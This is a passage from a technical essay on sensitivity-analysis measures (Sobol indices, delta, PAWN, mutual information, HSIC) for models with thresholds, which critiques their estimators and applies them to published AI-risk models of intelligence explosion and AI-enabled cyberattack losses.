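Estimation error also depends on the choice of formula. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022) tested eight estimators of the total index in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, using thousands of randomly assembled functions with 3 to 100 inputs and budgets of 10 to 1,000 runs. The median correlation between estimated and true ranks was about 0.9 for four of the estimators, including Jansen's, and between 0.2 and 0.35 for the other four. Those other four also produced some reversed rankings, often with indices below 0 or above 1. Even the better four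 lost accuracy when the inputs had lopsided distributions. Puy and colleagues built their functions from ten curves, one of which has a jump, but they did not examine rare jumps separately. The errors in the table above come from one of the best estimators available.

### Delta and narrow peaks

Kernel smoothing probably caused the error in the fire study, and it also fails in the small model, because a few extreme runs can widen its bell curves. At $p = 0.01$, learning $K$ confines ordinary harm to a block £0.25 million wide. A common rule scales the curves with the spread of the runs. With 10,000 runs, it gives them a standard deviation of £0.23 million, which is enough to hide the block's shape. The estimated delta of $K$ is then about 0.36 instead of 0.75. If the jump rises to £100 million, the true delta stays at 0.75 but the estimate falls to about 0.13, roughly what an input with no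 effect would get.

Plischke and Borgonovo's estimator, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, avoids this by working with ranks. It sorts the runs by harm and divides the input's values into equally likely classes. For each class, it tracks the gap between the cumulative curve for that class and the curve for all runs. If the class holds $n_m$ of the $n$ runs, the gap rises by $1/n_m - 1/n$ at each run in the class and falls by $1/n$ at every other run. A moving average over neighbouring runs removes the jitter. The estimator then takes the gap's largest absolute value in each stretch where the gap keeps the same sign, and adds these values to get the estimate for the class. The averaging window is measured in runs rather than pounds, so a few enormous losses can't widen it.

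In a test on a sum of two variables with such heavy tails that the output has no mean or variance, the new estimator recovered the exact deltas of 0.31 and 0.46. A kernel-based estimator did not settle on consistent values in samples of up to 65,536 runs.

That solves the problem of scale but not of rarity. With 32 classes, the moving average covers 193 runs, so in a sample of 10,000 it would blur a regime that contains only 100. The algorithm also has a weakness when crossings are common. Between two separate regimes, the true gap for an ordinary input returns exactly to zero, but the sample gap is slightly above or below zero. If the sample gap stays positive, the algorithm treats two peaks as one stretch and keeps only the higher. In the small model at even odds, this lowers the delta of $K$ from 0.75 to about 0.66 on average. Adding runs doesn't help, but running the estimator on each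 regime separately does, because when the regimes don't overlap, the delta of an ordinary input is the weighted average of its deltas in the two.

### Mutual information and duplicated points

A popular way to estimate mutual information uses distances between runs instead of density curves. For each run, the algorithm plots input against harm and finds the distance from that run to, say, its third-nearest neighbour. It then counts how many runs lie within that distance on each axis separately. Low counts imply a close link between the input and harm.

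The method assumes that no two points coincide, but 63% of the points in a bootstrap sample have at least one exact copy. A point and its copy have the same input and harm, which raises the score as if the two were linked, even when the input has no effect. The bootstrap scores are therefore too high, and the whole confidence interval can lie above the original estimate. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids the copies, as does using fresh model runs.

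Some threshold models produce ties without any resampling. In Perrier's model, harm is exactly zero in every run below the threshold. The remedy there is to split the calculation:

$$I(X_i;Y) = I(X_i;C) + p\,I(X_i;Y \mid \text{crossed}).$$

The first term is the information the input gives about whether capability has crossed the threshold. It is easy to estimate because $C$ has only two values. The second term uses only the runs above the threshold, where harm varies continuously. Plischke and Borgonovo's estimator of delta also assumes that the output has no ties, so it needs similar care.

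### Surrogates round off the jump

When a model takes hours to run, analysts often fit a surrogate, a fast approximation trained on a limited number of runs, and calculate the scores from that. Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, prefer this to computing an index from too few runs, as long as the analyst interprets the result in light of the surrogate's assumptions. Many surrogates assume a smooth function. A jump violates that assumption, and how much this distorts the scores depends on the sensitivity measure.

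Suppose a surrogate of the small model at even odds turns the jump into a straight ramp, and 15% of the capability draws fall on the ramp. Capability's Sobol index hardly changes and still rounds to 1.00. Its mutual information rises from 0.69 to 1.29 nats, while that of $K$ falls from 1.39 to 1.13, which reverses their ranking. The ramp adds levels of harm between the two peaks that the real model never produces, and capability can be inferred almost exactly from each of them. Fitting a separate surrogate on each side of the threshold prevents this if the analyst knows where the threshold is.

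### PAWN and its settings

PAWN needs no smoothing, but its score depends on how many intervals the analyst divides an input into and on the summary statistic. Suppose capability exceeds the threshold in the top 1% of its distribution. With ten equally likely intervals, a tenth of the runs in the top interval cross the threshold, compared with 1% of all runs, so the largest gap is 0.09. With 20 intervals it is 0.19, and with 100 it is 0.99. The mean gap is about 0.02 and the median gap is 0.01 in all three cases.

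Those are the values for unlimited runs. With 1,000 runs and ten intervals, random variation alone gives an input with no effect a mean of about 0.08, four times the true score of the crossing. More intervals would isolate the crossing better but leave fewer runs in each. With 100 intervals, an input with no effect scores about 0.26.

In *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2020), Arnald Puy, Samuele Lo Piano and Andrea Saltelli varied four settings at once: the number of runs (200 to 2,000), the number of intervals (5 to 20), the random choice of runs for the unconditional curve, and the summary statistic. They compared PAWN scores with total Sobol indices on four standard test functions with skewed outputs, which they expected to favour PAWN. When they excluded the maximum as a summary statistic, the number of runs explained up to about 60% of the variance in the PAWN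 scores and the number of intervals up to about 20%, while the choice between mean and median made almost no difference.

Their most serious finding concerns screening, which means separating influential inputs from non-influential ones. One test function has 20 inputs, six of which act only through interactions. The distributions of PAWN scores for these six overlapped by 75–95% with those of non-influential inputs. For total Sobol indices, the overlap between influential and non-influential inputs was at most 5%. With better settings (2,500 to 4,000 runs, 15 to 20 intervals, and a summary statistic other than the maximum), PAWN's overlap was still 35–90%.

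Only part of the disagreement is estimation error. Even when calculated exactly, PAWN can give a low score to an input that acts only through interactions, as in the earlier example of an attack's start time and duration. So the comparison shows that PAWN is unsuitable for ruling out inputs, but not that its estimates are poor.

A second test function, the ratio of two random variables, shows the opposite mistake. Pianosi and Wagener cited it as a success for PAWN because PAWN clearly separates the two inputs, while their Sobol estimates overlap. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli point out that the exact total index is 0.546 for both inputs, so the Sobol estimates should overlap.

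Pianosi and Wagener replied in the SAFE Toolbox documentation that the experiments do not fully support the article's strong conclusions. They say they made this point when they reviewed the manuscript, and that the further analysis they included was ignored. They have published the review and its code. According to Venton and Wright, the response shows that the poor results came from combinations of settings that a user who understood the method would be unlikely to choose.

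The objection is fair for the original range of settings, but it doesn't explain the failures that remained with better settings. Two hundred runs in 20 intervals leave ten runs per curve, and an input with no effect then scores about 0.34. The article describes the common practice of treating Sobol estimates below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, and its main chart of Sobol estimates omits values outside that range. Venton and Wright also advise against replacing such values, because an impossible value is a sign that the sample is too small. Omitting them may have made the Sobol estimates look steadier than they were.

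### A dummy input as the noise floor

*Comparison of variance-based and moment-independent global sensitivity analysis approaches by application* (Khorashadi Zadeh, Nossent and colleagues, 2017) applied total Sobol indices and PAWN to 26 parameters of the Soil and Water Assessment Tool, a river-basin model. The model simulated daily flow in part of the River Zenne in Belgium. The outputs were two measures of fit to the observed flow, one with a skewed distribution and one whose distribution had a slight second peak. Each method took about 250,000 model runs.

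To decide which parameters mattered, they calculated the score of a dummy parameter, which has no effect on the model. Its true score is zero, so any nonzero estimate is error. They estimated the dummy's score for PAWN by comparing samples in which every parameter varied freely, and for Sobol by reusing existing runs.

Both methods put the same 11 parameters above the dummy on the skewed output. On the second output, the charts show the same 12 for both methods, although the text mentions one swap. The order differed more. For example, the conductivity of the river bed came 5th on PAWN and 12th on Sobol for the second output. The Sobol scores on that output were nearly equal from 5th place down, so their order there means little. Khorashadi Zadeh and colleagues suggest that skewness and the second peak prevent Sobol indices from separating the influential parameters. A wider spread of PAWN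 scores doesn't show that they are more accurate, though, particularly as the study used the maximum over ten values of each parameter. With a 1% chance of crossing, ten random values of capability would include one above the threshold in only about one analysis in ten. The score would be about 0.99 in that analysis and 0.01 in the other nine.

They also ran a significance test at each of the ten values, at the 5% level. On one output, the test flagged the dummy itself at one value. Ten independent tests at that level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so a single significant value is weak evidence. But in a threshold model it may be the only sign of a rare crossing, so it makes sense to run more simulations around that value before dismissing the result.

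### Checks before calling a disagreement real

The first step is to count the threshold crossings in the sample. If there are only a handful, any confidence interval calculated from those runs is of little use. If there are enough, the analyst can repeat the analysis with new draws and record how often two inputs swap ranks, which is more informative than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

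A dummy input needs no extra runs for delta, PAWN or mutual information, because shuffling one input's values among the existing runs breaks any link with harm. It is useless with the Jansen estimator, which gives a dummy a score of exactly zero in every sample. Khorashadi Zadeh and colleagues classify a parameter that scores below the dummy as non-influential, but such a score shows only that the sample can't detect an effect. At $p = 0.01$, the crossing contributes 92% of the variance, yet its PAWN score would be indistinguishable from noise with 1,000 runs.

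A second estimator helps only if it fails in a different way. Two kernel methods with the same bandwidth rule could agree on the same wrong answer. Recalculating with the logarithm of harm is another quick test, since delta, PAWN and mutual information should not change. When Plischke and Borgonovo took logarithms of the output of Level E, a model of radiation from buried nuclear waste, the estimates became more stable but the ranking changed. A changed ranking is legitimate for Sobol indices, but for the other three measures it would reveal an estimation error.

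Some errors show up in the scores themselves, such as a mean PAWN above delta. Plischke and Borgonovo prove that the average Kuiper distance, which is at least as large as mean PAWN, can't exceed delta either. It needs no smoothing, so it provides a good lower limit on delta. In the small model at $p = 0.01$ it is 0.74 for $K$, which rules out the kernel estimate of 0.36 for delta. Pinsker's inequality also requires mutual information to be at least $2\delta_i^2$. Chen and Li's scores for fuel age violate this bound, because a delta of 0.100 requires at least 0.020 nats of mutual information and they report 0.011.

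Finally, the analyst can run the same software on a model whose sensitivity measures are known exactly, using the number of runs, crossing probability and jump size from the real analysis. The small model is suitable if harm jumps at the threshold. If harm only changes slope there, the test model should also have a change in slope instead of a jump, because an estimator that handles a distribution with two separate peaks may still blur one with a narrow peak and a long shoulder.

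## What changes when the question is only whether the threshold is crossed?

Most of the problems so far have come from heavy tails, narrow peaks and the size of the jump. These disappear when the model's output is only yes or no. For example, a regulator might ask only whether AI capability has passed a threshold, and leave someone else to assess the consequences. The output is then $C$, which is 1 if capability has passed the threshold and 0 if it hasn't.

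Learning an input can change only one thing about such an output, its probability. Everything the four measures need is therefore in one curve,

$$q_i(x) = \Pr(C = 1 \mid X_i = x),$$

which gives the crossing probability once the analyst knows that $X_i$ equals $x$. Its average over the input's distribution is $p$.

The mean of a yes-or-no output is its probability, so the first-order Sobol index is the variance of the curve divided by $p(1-p)$, the variance of $C$. For delta, the probability that has to move when the analyst learns $x$ is $|q_i(x) - p|$. PAWN gives the same number, because the cumulative curve of $C$ is flat between 0 and 1, at a height of $1-p$ before the analyst learns $x$ and $1-q_i(x)$ afterwards. Mutual information is the average relative entropy between the two yes-or-no distributions:

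$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}{p(1-p)}, \qquad \delta_i = \text{mean PAWN} = \mathbb{E}\,|q_i - p|,$$

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left[q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p} + (1-q_i)\ln\frac{1-q_i}{1-p}\right].$$

In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) treat the Sobol index and the mean absolute deviation as two members of one family, differing only in whether they square the distance between $q_i$ and $p$. They also divide the absolute deviation by its largest possible value, $2p(1-p)$, which turns delta into a share between 0 and 1. Mutual information can also be divided by its maximum, the entropy of $C$, which is safe here because $C$ is a yes-or-no outcome with no units.

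Some earlier objections no longer apply. The variance of $C$ can't exceed 1/4, so the Sobol indices always exist unless $C$ is already certain. A first-order index of zero now means that the input and output are independent, because the probability of crossing is the same at every value of the input, which leaves no dependence for the other measures to detect. In the small model with a jump in harm, the number of criminal gangs scores zero on every measure, since it doesn't affect whether capability has crossed the threshold.

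Interactions can still make an influential input appear to have no effect. In the earlier example of an attack's start time and duration, the chance that the attack ends before 6 a.m. stays at 25% when the analyst learns either one alone, so both curves are flat.

### Two inputs that the measures rank differently

The measures still summarise the curve in different ways, so their rankings can differ. Suppose $p$ is 0.1. Input A is whether a particular research idea works, which has a 5% chance. If it works, a crossing is certain; if it doesn't, the crossing probability is 5.3%. Input B is whether investment in AI keeps growing, which has a 50% chance. If it does, the crossing probability is 20%; if it doesn't, a crossing is impossible. A and B must belong to separate models. If they were independent inputs of one model, the idea could work while investment stopped growing, and a crossing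 would then be both certain and impossible.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Delta and mean PAWN | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information as a share of its maximum | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Delta as a share of its maximum | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Learning B always moves the probability by 0.1. Learning A usually moves it by less than 0.05 but occasionally by 0.9. The average movements are almost equal, at 0.10 for B and 0.09 for A. The Sobol index ranks A far ahead because it squares each movement, which makes the rare large one dominate. Relative entropy also gives large movements extra weight, though less than squaring does. PAWN's other summary statistics show larger differences but disagree on the ranking. The median is higher for B (0.10 versus 0.05), while the maximum is higher for A (0.9 versus 0.1).

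The measures can disagree only within limits. For a given delta, the first-order Sobol index must lie between $\delta^2/[p(1-p)]$ and $\delta/[2p(1-p)]$. With a delta of 0.1 and $p = 0.1$, that range is 0.11 to 0.56. B is at the bottom of the range because all its movements are the same size. Mutual information in nats can never exceed the Sobol index. A reader who has only a published Sobol index can use these bounds to roughly estimate the other measures.

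In some cases the measures must agree. If one input's crossing probabilities are a more spread-out version of another's, with the same average, the first input scores at least as high on every measure. For example, an exact measurement of capability always scores at least as high as a noisy one. A and B can't be ordered this way, because only A can make a crossing certain and only B can rule one out.

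Delta's share is easy to calculate by sorting the runs into those that crossed the threshold and those that didn't, then comparing the input's distribution in the two groups. The total variation distance between the two distributions equals delta's share, $\delta/[2p(1-p)]$. The research idea works in half of the runs that cross and in none of the others, so the distance is 0.50. Investment keeps growing in all the runs that cross and in 44% of the others, so the distance is 0.56. According to Raguet and Marrel's *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018), Spear and Hornberger compared the two groups in 1980 using the largest gap between the cumulative curves. That gap equals delta's share whenever the crossing probability only rises or only falls with the input.

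Borgonovo's case against variance is weak here because $p$ determines the whole distribution of $C$. Someone who forecasts a crossing with probability $p$ has an expected squared error, or Brier score, of $p(1-p)$. The Sobol index $S_i$ is the share of that error they would expect to remove by learning input $i$. Mutual information is the corresponding expected gain on the logarithmic score, so choosing between the Sobol index and mutual information means choosing how to score forecasts.

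### Rare crossings depend on combinations

Asking a yes-or-no question can create interactions in a model that had none. Il Idrissi and colleagues add three independent normal variables with equal variances and ask whether the sum exceeds a threshold. The sum itself has no interactions, so each input explains a third of its variance. For the yes-or-no question, the scores of each input are as follows:

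| Sobol index of each input | The sum itself | Crossing, $p = 0.5$ | Crossing, $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

A rare crossing usually needs several inputs to be high at once, as in the earlier example of capable agents and weak defences. At $p = 0.01$, the model's three inputs separately account for only 17% of the variance, and the rest comes from interactions between them.

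To account for the rest, Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer Shapley effects, because these still sum to 1 when the inputs are correlated. They define one version for the variance of $C$ and one for its mean absolute deviation. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) estimates the variance version by importance sampling, which concentrates the runs where crossings are likely.

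### Will AI research accelerate by itself?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies Sobol indices to the yes-or-no question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed. Tadepalli calls such acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion.

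The model divides research into tasks and lets AI progress help research in two ways. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks that only humans can do become a bottleneck. Capability alone isn't enough either, because it spreads the same computing power over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

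$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}.$$

The efficiency return $r_E$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return $r_C$ is the number of times maximum research output doubles for the same increase in effort, where the maximum is what could be done if computing power were unlimited and only the human tasks limited research. When a return is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough improvement to support the next doubling.

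Six uncertain inputs determine the two returns. The time horizon in the table is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. Growth rates are in logarithmic units, so 0.92 means a 2.5-fold increase in a year.

| Input | Central value | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress, $g_\nu$ | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research labour, $g_R$ | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
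| How quickly long tasks become rare, $k$ | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| How easily one task substitutes for another, $\sigma$ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth, $s$ | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon, $g_h$ | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7% and neither in 7%. The share of draws that produced an explosion rose steeply with efficiency progress, from none in the slowest fifth to 85% in the fastest fifth.

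The study gives no total indices, but its figures imply one for efficiency progress. The five other inputs jointly explain 24% of the variance. The inputs are independent, so the remaining 76% must involve efficiency progress, alone or in combination with other inputs. Its total index is therefore 0.76, of which 0.45 is its own effect and 0.31 comes from interactions. The headline figure of 45% understates how much depends on efficiency progress. Interactions are expected because fast efficiency progress leads to an explosion only if the capability condition also holds.

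The other measures also rank efficiency progress first and research labour second, so the choice of measure here doesn't change which input an analyst would study first. Recalculating from the published distributions reproduces the Sobol indices and gives efficiency progress a delta of about 0.30 and a mutual information of about 0.28 nats. Research labour has a delta of about 0.14 and a mutual information of about 0.06 nats. The bounds above limit each of the other four inputs to a delta below about 0.08 and a mutual information below about 0.03 nats.

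The choice of input distributions may matter more. Tadepalli writes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and the four sources used range from 0.09 to 1.17 per year. The pooled distribution averages the sources' rates and their margins of error but leaves out the disagreement between the sources, so it gives virtually no probability to rates near 0.09. If the analyst instead draws from each source in proportion to its weight, the share of explosions stays at about 50%, while the first-order index of efficiency progress rises to roughly 0.53. The ranking stays the same, and the case for better data on efficiency gets stronger.

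The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, much of it noisy and based on past AI development. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also omits the computing power that experiments need, which could be a major bottleneck, and any explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than humans. The Sobol indices depend on the same ranges and omissions.

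A yes-or-no output also omits how far the result is from the threshold. Tadepalli calls the lower of the two returns the binding return. Its median is 0.99, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 2.21. In the long run, each additional 1% of cumulative research changes the growth rate of AI technology by *r* − 1 per cent, where *r* is the binding return. A return of 1.01 would therefore barely accelerate progress and one of 2.21 would accelerate it sharply, but both count as a yes. Roughly a fifth of the draws lie within 10% of the threshold, where a tiny change in an input can reverse the answer. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07, but they produce opposite answers.

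### What drives the crossing, and what drives harm afterwards

Raguet and Marrel separate two questions that a single score for harm combines. Target analysis identifies which inputs influence whether the output enters a critical range. Conditional analysis identifies which inputs influence the output within that range. For a river behind a dyke, target analysis identifies what causes a flood, and conditional analysis identifies what determines its depth. Tadepalli's indices belong to target analysis, so they don't show which input would determine the speed of an explosion once it had begun.

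This separation explains part of the earlier disagreement about the small model. In that model, only the crossing matters for the target question, and of the two ranked inputs, only the number of gangs matters for the conditional question. When the two regimes don't overlap, an input's mutual information with harm is exactly its target score plus its average score within the regimes. The number of gangs ranked first because it provides a lot of information about harm within each regime, even though it provides none about which regime applies.

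Marrel and Chabridon (2021), in *Statistical developments for target and conditional sensitivity analysis*, find that target and conditional results can differ widely. An example of Raguet and Marrel's is simple enough to calculate. The output is the smaller of two independent inputs, $N$ and $U$, where $N$ follows a standard normal distribution and $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The critical range is the top tenth of outcomes, which begins at about 0.62. The first-order Sobol indices are:

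| Question | $N$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the output overall? | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| What drives the crossing? | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| What drives the output after a crossing? | 0.21 | 0.65 |

$N$ matters more overall because it is negative half the time, and the output then equals $N$ whatever $U$ is. $N$ is also more informative about whether the threshold is crossed, because both inputs must exceed 0.62 for a crossing and $N$ does so less often. When the threshold is crossed, $N$ is above 1 in 59% of cases, and the output then equals $U$. Among crossings, $U$ therefore matters more.

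Some of the largest gaps in practice between the two rankings come from nuclear safety. *Statistical approaches in nuclear safety problems* (Marrel, 2022) describes a simulated loss of coolant in a pressurised water reactor, with 96 uncertain inputs and 889 runs. The output is the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel, and the critical range is the hottest tenth of runs, above about 673 °C. The time at which the coolant pumps stop ranks first both for temperature overall and for entering the critical range. The size of the break ranks second for temperature overall but fourth for entering the critical range, and another input drops from fifth to last of the 19 with a detectable influence. Marrel orders the inputs by the p-values of statistical tests, which measure the strength of the evidence for an effect and only indirectly its size, so small changes of rank mean little,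 though the drop from fifth to nineteenth is harder to dismiss.

In conditional analysis, unlike target analysis, inputs that are independent across all runs usually become dependent among the runs that crossed the threshold. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) makes the same point, noting that conditioning on a critical event changes the distributions of the inputs as well as that of the output. The usual paired-run estimators of Sobol indices assume independent inputs, so they no longer work. Raguet and Marrel suggest keeping all the runs but setting the output of every run outside the critical range to the average inside it, so that those runs add no variance of their own. In their tests, this gave the right ranking but imprecise scores.

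### A measure based on similarity

Marrel and Chabridon consider Sobol indices impractical for both questions and recommend the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). The analyst chooses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are, for example 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. HSIC then measures whether runs with similar inputs also tend to have similar outputs. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the input and output are independent.

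For target analysis, the natural output kernel is 1 if two runs are on the same side of the threshold and 0 if they aren't. HSIC then reduces to

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q_i(X) - p)(q_i(X') - p)\,k(X, X')\big],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws of the input and $k$ is the input's kernel. This again depends on the crossing curve, but the kernel blurs the curve by mixing nearby values. A wide kernel can therefore hide a crossing that occurs only in a narrow part of an input's range. Putting an input on a logarithmic scale can also change its score, which never happens with the four main measures.

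Analysts usually divide HSIC by a normalising constant so that it lies between 0 and 1, which can reverse a ranking. With a kernel that counts only identical values as similar, the research idea (A) has a raw HSIC of 0.008 and investment (B) has 0.010. After normalisation they score 0.47 and 0.11, which equal their Sobol indices. A's raw score is low because two random runs seldom both contain a research idea that works.

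R Documentation's *sensiHSIC* page describes software for both kinds of analysis. It says a hundred runs can be enough for an accurate estimate and correlated inputs are allowed, but calls interpretability HSIC's main drawback. Separating an input's own effect from its interactions requires independent inputs and a restricted set of kernels, and the software can't do this for conditional analysis. At $p = 0.01$, a hundred runs would contain only one crossing on average, which is too few to recover a crossing curve with any kernel.

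Marrel and Chabridon address rare crossings by giving partial credit to near misses. A run just short of the critical range scores slightly below 1 instead of 0, and the score falls with distance from the range. Raguet and Marrel found that partial credit made most of their conditional estimates more precise. It failed on the target question with one estimator of mutual information, which gave the same sensitivity scores as an analysis of the whole output. That estimator first converts outputs to ranks, which partial credit left almost unchanged.

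Giving partial credit for near misses assumes that they resemble crossings. If harm jumps from about £10 million to about £50 million at the threshold, a run in which capability falls just short has harm of about £10 million, like any other run below the threshold, so near misses can't be identified from harm alone. An analyst who can see inside the model should base the partial credit on the distance between capability and the threshold or, in Tadepalli's model, between the binding return and 1.

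## Which sensitivity measures do AI risk models use now?

Tadepalli applied Sobol indices to one yes-or-no question. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, applied delta to the yearly losses from cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to spies who work for the most capable states.

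### How SaferAI's models work

Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. The models treat an attack as a series of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, all of which the attacker must complete. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of completing each step.

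Murray and colleagues measure AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report. They rank the tasks by difficulty and describe an AI system by the hardest task it can complete. Experts then estimate each risk model's factors, assuming that attackers have such a system. Nine human experts did this for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight models, the estimates come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity specialists.

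Every expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each set of answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, they pick one expert at random, draw all the factors from that expert's distributions and multiply them. The output is a distribution of expected yearly losses in dollars. They repeat this for three settings: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and AI that can complete every task in both benchmarks. They call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

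### Shapley values and delta answer different questions

To explain why losses rise as AI improves, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values. These come from the same rule as the Shapley effects described earlier, but here the rule divides up a rise in risk instead of the variance. Taking logarithms turns the product of the four factors into a sum, so each factor's Shapley value is simply

$$\phi_i = \ln\frac{U_i}{B_i},$$

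where $B_i$ is the factor's mean without AI and $U_i$ its mean with AI. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives percentages. Delta, by contrast, compares nothing across settings. It shows how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty about losses within one setting.

A made-up example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose AI raises expected losses ninefold, and the logarithm of each uncertain factor follows a bell curve, independently of the others:

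| Factor | Change due to AI | Shapley share of the rise | Share of the variance of log losses | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | × 3 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Attempts per attacker | none | 0% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Chance of success | × 2 | 32% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Damage per success | × 1.5 | 18% | 70% | 0.43 |

The number of attackers accounts for half the rise but has a delta of zero, because the analyst knows it exactly. AI doesn't change attempts per attacker, so they contribute nothing to the rise, though they are still uncertain.

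In the nine real models, no factor dominates the Shapley values. The largest contributor varies from model to model and is never the number of attempts. Some values are negative, and in two models expected losses fall between the first setting and the second. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for this. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would sometimes hinder a skilled attacker, and they often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline.

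The second reason is that the attribution can show a fall in risk when an expert only sounds more certain. For quantities such as damage, the mean of the fitted distribution is $(a + 4m + b)/6$, where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the range and $m$ is the best guess. With a range of 0 to 100 and a best guess of 10, the mean is 23.3. Narrowing the range to 0 to 20 lowers the mean to 10, although the best guess hasn't changed.

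The Shapley values also explain the product of the mean factors, which differs from mean losses if experts who give a high value for one factor tend to give high values for others. Suppose one expert sets two factors to 1 and another sets both to 10. The product of the means is 30.25, but the mean of the products, which the Monte Carlo runs estimate, is 50.5.

### Do all four factors contribute similarly?

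Murray and colleagues conclude from their deltas that all the factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty, because learning any one of them is not enough to explain the distribution of losses. That reason is too weak to support the conclusion, since no single factor is enough in the example above either, yet the deltas there range from 0 to 0.43.

The estimator could also make factors with unequal influence look alike. Murray and colleagues used kernel densities, and if they smoothed losses in dollars rather than log dollars, a few very large losses could have caused the same bias as in the small model.

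The largest omission is capability, and a better estimator would not correct it. Murray and colleagues held the benchmark score constant within each setting, so it adds no uncertainty and has no delta. Their deltas describe each capability level separately and leave out uncertainty about which level applies.

The simulated experts' reasoning suggests that this uncertainty could matter a great deal. They often described narrow bottlenecks that hold back much greater offensive capability until AI gets past them. For attacks on large infrastructure, they consistently wrote that the AI of October 2025 couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to complete every benchmark task probably could. Such a threshold would split a risk model into two regimes, although what a language model writes when simulating an expert is weak evidence that the threshold exists.

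Because the deltas are calculated at a fixed capability, they also can't show how much a better measurement of capability would reduce the uncertainty about losses. This limits their use in choosing evaluations, which mostly measure capability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk models can show where further evaluations would help most by identifying the largest sources of uncertainty.

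Delta could also understate the importance of factors that drive the largest losses, because it ignores how far losses move. A factor that mainly decides whether losses land in the top few per cent could account for much of the expected loss and still have a low delta. In the ransomware model, the human experts' distributions are so skewed that mean losses exceed the losses in at least three quarters of the runs, and the upper tail gets longer as capability rises. The simulated experts' tails do not lengthen in this way. The other eight models use only simulated experts, so they could miss any effect of longer tails.

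The Sobol indices are well defined despite these long tails because all the fitted distributions have upper limits. But Murray and colleagues think real damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which experts find hard to allow for when they estimate a mean, and they suggest modelling that tail separately.

### A reanalysis that would test this

An analyst could use SaferAI's models to test whether the measures disagree in a realistic model of AI risk. The network already allows a distribution over benchmark scores instead of a fixed score. They could assign probability $p$ to the scores above a suspected bottleneck and $1-p$ to those below it, then repeat the analysis for many values of $p$.

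The four factors would be awkward inputs for this test because they all depend on the benchmark score and the expert, so they aren't independent. The analyst could instead calculate sensitivity scores for the benchmark result, the choice of expert and each factor's percentile within that expert's distribution. The simulation draws these inputs independently. The choice of expert is worth scoring separately because, in some settings, human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten on how much AI raises the losses.

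For each value of $p$, the analyst would calculate total Sobol indices, mutual information, and delta with a rank-based estimator. If the benchmark result ranked much higher on the Sobol index than on delta, the disagreement in the small model would also appear in a model that people use. If all the measures ranked it alike, the threshold would matter less for the choice of measure than it does in the small model. Repeating the comparison at a fixed benchmark score, with only the human estimates, would show whether long tails alone can make the measures disagree.

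The analyst should use all the available task levels, since the bottleneck may not lie between the two published AI settings. The simulated experts' estimates of total losses don't rise steadily with task difficulty, so the losses may not jump at a single point.

Safeguards could introduce a second threshold. SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying everything else in the model by the chance that attackers get such access. That factor would be a threshold input if safeguards either hold or fail completely.

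### Forecasts of AI progress

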